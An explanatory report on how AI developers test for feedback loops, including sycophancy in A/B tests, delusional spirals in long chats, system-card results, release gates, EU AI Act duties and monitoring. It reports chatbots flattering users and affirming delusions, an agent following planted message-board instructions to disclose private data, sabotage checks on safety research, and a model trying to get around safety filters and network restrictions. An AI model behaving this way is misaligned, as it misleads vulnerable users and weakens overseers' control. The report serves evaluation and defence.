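The A/B test could not catch the problem because it measured approval, which the new reward signal also encouraged. If users prefer flattery, a more flattering model gets a better result. The test also averaged over all users. Suppose the new version raises the approval rate from 70% to 72%, but 20 users in 10,000 enter a delusional spiral and reject every reply. The overall rate would still be about 71.9%. In practice, people in a spiral may give very good ratings, at least at first. A spiral can also take longer to develop than a short test lasts; Allan Brooks's conversation went on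 for three weeks.

A single-shot test would probably have caught the flattery. A tester could have asked the old and new versions the same questions, with the user favouring one answer in half the prompts and the opposite answer in the rest, and counted how often each version agreed with the user. Users noticed the change within days, so finding it didn't require a long simulation like Spiral-Bench.

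Single-shot tests can miss failures that depend on a conversation's history. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested models with simulated users who made delusional claims. The models affirmed claims in conversation that they correctly criticised in isolation. When told to be honest, a model disagreed somewhat but drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns. Luthra suspects that the model's earlier endorsements outweigh the correction, but did not test this. Most of the experiments used only one model.

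To test the rating path, OpenAI could have used its reward signals to score pairs of replies, one honest and one flattering, and counted how often the flattering reply scored higher. This would measure how strongly the selection stage favours flattery before any training. To test the role of memory, it could have run the same conversations with memory on and off. The combined effect is harder to test because three changes that can each be on or off give eight versions, and testing each change separately leaves out the four versions that combine changes.

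In its first account, OpenAI said the problem came from giving too much weight to short-term feedback, and that it would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But a user who believes a chatbot has helped them make a great discovery may be satisfied for weeks, so long-term satisfaction also needs an independent check.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and try some models with volunteers first. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Previously, its blocking tests had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

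### Developers' tests of long conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced the 15 August version of GPT-5 and introduced new sets of test questions on emotional reliance and mental health. The update may explain why Kirgis and colleagues found much better behaviour in early October than Spiral-Bench had recorded in mid-August. However, they tested the model through the API, while OpenAI's comparison covers the default model in ChatGPT.

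By 2026 OpenAI was also testing whole conversations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial simulated users in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These are closed-loop tests because the conversation changes in response to the model's replies. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists the same kind of test. None of the Astra card's headings on safety, health or alignment mentions sycophancy, although the simulated conversations may cover some of it.

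The score in these tests is the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. Like Spiral-Bench's average, this score can hide escalation. It is also higher than the share of conversations in which every reply complies. If each reply has a 98% chance of complying, independently of the others, only 67% of 20-reply conversations will comply throughout.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests that score whole conversations. Policy experts write a user persona with goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays it. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The table shows the results for suicide and self-harm, with single-prompt results for comparison. The API results are for the model without a system prompt, and Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer chatbot.

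| Model | Single prompt, API | Conversation, API | Conversation, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | Not available |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.28% | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |

Mythos 5 had the highest score on single prompts and the lowest in conversations, although the margins of error for conversations are wide. Some of the gap between the two kinds of test arises because one bad reply fails a whole conversation. If Opus 5 had a constant 99.28% chance of handling each reply well, 87% of 20-reply conversations would pass, and conversations would need about 51 replies for the pass rate to fall to 69%. Either the prompts in these conversations are harder or the model gets worse as they continue. A neutral-text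 control would help to show which.

Anthropic also runs an automated audit of each model, with about 3,200 sessions based on about 1,600 scenarios. Another Claude model acts as an investigator that can play the user, invent the results of software tools, rewind the conversation and write earlier replies in the tested model's voice. Writing those replies resembles planting errors, as described in earlier sections. Mythos 5 then judges the transcripts on several dozen measures, including sycophancy, encouragement of delusions and "character drift", the loss of desirable traits during very long interactions.

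Opus 5 had less character drift than the three models Anthropic compared it with. When a user insisted on a false claim that contradicted the model's knowledge, Opus 5 gave in more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, but less often than other recent Claude models.

Anthropic warns that the audit's absolute scores are hard to interpret because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every measure, whatever the transcript's subject. If 1% of scenarios involved a delusional user and the model's score for encouraging delusions rose from 1 to 6 in those, the average over all scenarios would rise by only 0.05. Anthropic mainly uses the scores to compare models, but a tester looking for loops would also need separate scores for the relevant scenarios at each turn.

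People who tried early versions of Opus 5 inside Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes looped, repeatedly reconsidering its answer or checking results it had already verified, especially at higher effort settings. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. Testers can use such reports as real examples when building an edge-case test.

### Tests between models

In one of its tests of communication between agents, OpenAI gives an agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent can reach a simulated message board that contains instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence about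 ordinary use.

The messages were already on the board when the test began, so the test measures whether an agent adopts a bad instruction but not whether agents pass it around. This corresponds roughly to β, the chance that one message persuades its reader, in the equation Xie, Zhu and colleagues used for the spread of a claim. The test doesn't measure how quickly agents drop the instruction or whether it comes back to them. OpenAI also says its measurements don't cover communication between one user's agents in the same coding software, a kind of communication it had noticed in internal testing.

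Anthropic's audit had little coverage of groups of agents. Before publication, the company had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 found that the draft omitted early evidence that Opus 5 could pass on claims from agents it was directing without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to test such settings in future. Passing on unverified claims could matter a great deal in a loop, because in Xie and colleagues' experiments, claims planted in a coordinating agent spread much further than those planted in a worker.

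### Open tools and outside evaluators

Researchers outside these companies can run similar audits with open software. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model plays the user and another scores the transcript. Anthropic included comparisons made with Petri in the system card for an earlier Claude model. Luthra adapted an open set of simulated users that Tim Hua built to study psychosis. Such tools let others repeat a test, but they have the same problems as the developers' simulations, including simulated users that don't behave like real people and judge models that score sympathy as sycophancy. If the simulated user, judge and tested model all come from one company, they may also share blind spots.

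The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of Opus 5 before its release. It checked whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, refuse to help with it, or recognise a test. In some runs, the institute gave the model a history in which it had already begun to sabotage the research and checked whether it continued. This replay test checks whether past misbehaviour leads to more, but it does not measure growth over many rounds. The institute also tested Astra, as did Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Most of the published work on delusional conversations comes from academic groups such as Kirgis and colleagues.

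### Blocking a release

A poor test result often leads to a repair instead of a delay. When Anthropic's testers found that Opus 5 gave long, overly detailed replies about self-harm and speculated about diagnoses, the company changed the system prompt on Claude.ai before release. It says the change meaningfully reduced these behaviours. Software that uses the model through the API lacks these instructions unless its developers add similar ones. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic likewise said that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with some weaknesses and that it was working to fix them when training future models.

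OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra models must pass before wider internal use as coding agents. These tests address the risk that agents will break out of their limits. It is less clear what result in a mental-health simulation would stop a release. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to adversarial prompts, and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. This only partly fixed the problem.

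In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, and found some decline on safety measures, but thought that most scores were still very high and that the scoring rules were probably often at fault. thezvi also asked what results on biological and cyber risks would have changed Anthropic's mind. That question also applies to tests for feedback loops, because a developer who sets the limit after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to pass the model.

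The burden of proof matters as much as the limit. In the hospital example, the smaller test gave a 95% interval for the gain from 0.98 to 1.24. This model would pass under a rule that blocks release only if the gain is clearly above 1, but not under a rule that allows release only if the gain is clearly below 1. A small test favours release under the first rule and delay under the second, so developers need to choose the rule and the size of the test together.

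Wide margins of error cause a similar problem in current tests. If the margin of 9 points for Opus 5 is a 95% interval, it corresponds to about 100 independent conversations. Anthropic would need about 440 conversations with each model to detect a fall from 69% to 60% by the usual statistical standards.

### Legal duties

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

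This clearly covers a credit-scoring system that retrains on its own past decisions. It may not cover a chatbot whose parameters stay fixed while its earlier replies return through the context, and a general-purpose chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. The same paragraph requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors from interaction with people or other systems. That duty doesn't depend on continued learning, so it could apply to loops through users or other models.

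Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models and others with a comparable impact. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents. A fault that causes delusional spirals across hundreds of millions of users might be a systemic risk, though a spiral in one user isn't.

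Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Neither article specifies how many rounds a test must run, whether the model's output must return as input, who should play the user or what failure rate is acceptable. A developer could therefore do extensive adversarial testing for Article 55 using only single prompts and never observe a loop. That approach may become harder to defend as closed-loop tests become common, because developers are required to follow the state of the art. Documents such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models set out more detailed expectations. Anthropic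 says its compliance framework covers this code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

### Staged release and monitoring

Long closed-loop tests take a lot of computation because the model receives the whole conversation again on every turn. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, a 20-turn conversation requires 105,000 input tokens, and a 200-turn conversation requires about 10 million, or roughly 96 times as many. Software can reduce the computation by reusing earlier results.

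Finding rare loops also takes many conversations. If an update doubles the share of users who enter a spiral from 20 to 40 in 10,000, a tester needs about 11,700 conversations with each version to detect the change. At 200 turns each, that comes to about 235 billion tokens of input, not counting the simulated users or the judge. Common failures take far fewer conversations to detect. The test of a chatbot's first reply described earlier needs about 320 conversations of 20 turns each, or 6,400 replies from the tested model.

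A staged release, in which a developer gives a new version to gradually larger groups of users, can reveal rare loops with less computing, but it involves real people. With the same invented rates, the new version would lead to about 23 more spirals than the old one if 11,700 users received it, and a million more if all 500 million weekly users did. A small first stage makes most sense for rare loops that simulations are unlikely to find, after cheaper tests have ruled out common ones.

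Each stage also has to last long enough for a feedback loop to develop. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to everyone over two days, so there was no time to learn from the first users. Several weeks would have been long enough for a spiral like Brooks's to develop. Even that is too short for a loop through ratings, because ratings affect the model only when the next update is trained.

Between simulation and release, developers can rerun past work with the new model. OpenAI did this with more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. For chatbots, a simulated user would have to take over after the new model's first reply.

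Monitoring after release can reveal problems too rare for tests to catch. Anthropic monitored internal use and found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it checked. A test with 3,000 outputs would probably miss behaviour that rare. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates software tools, and says this takes significant computing power. Both companies use this monitoring mainly to look for misbehaving agents. Monitoring for delusional spirals would mean analysing private conversations, and most alarms would be false if spirals are rare.

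Developers can monitor for loops without reading every conversation by running the same closed-loop tests every week on both the website and the API, and by checking a small random sample of long conversations. Thumbs-up ratings can't be the main signal, for the same reason they failed in the A/B test.

A rollback stops a faulty model from writing new replies, but its earlier replies may already be in users' memories, saved notes or training data. In the GPT-4o case, people had also rated the flattering replies while that version was in use. Those ratings can be used to train a later model unless developers record which version received each one.
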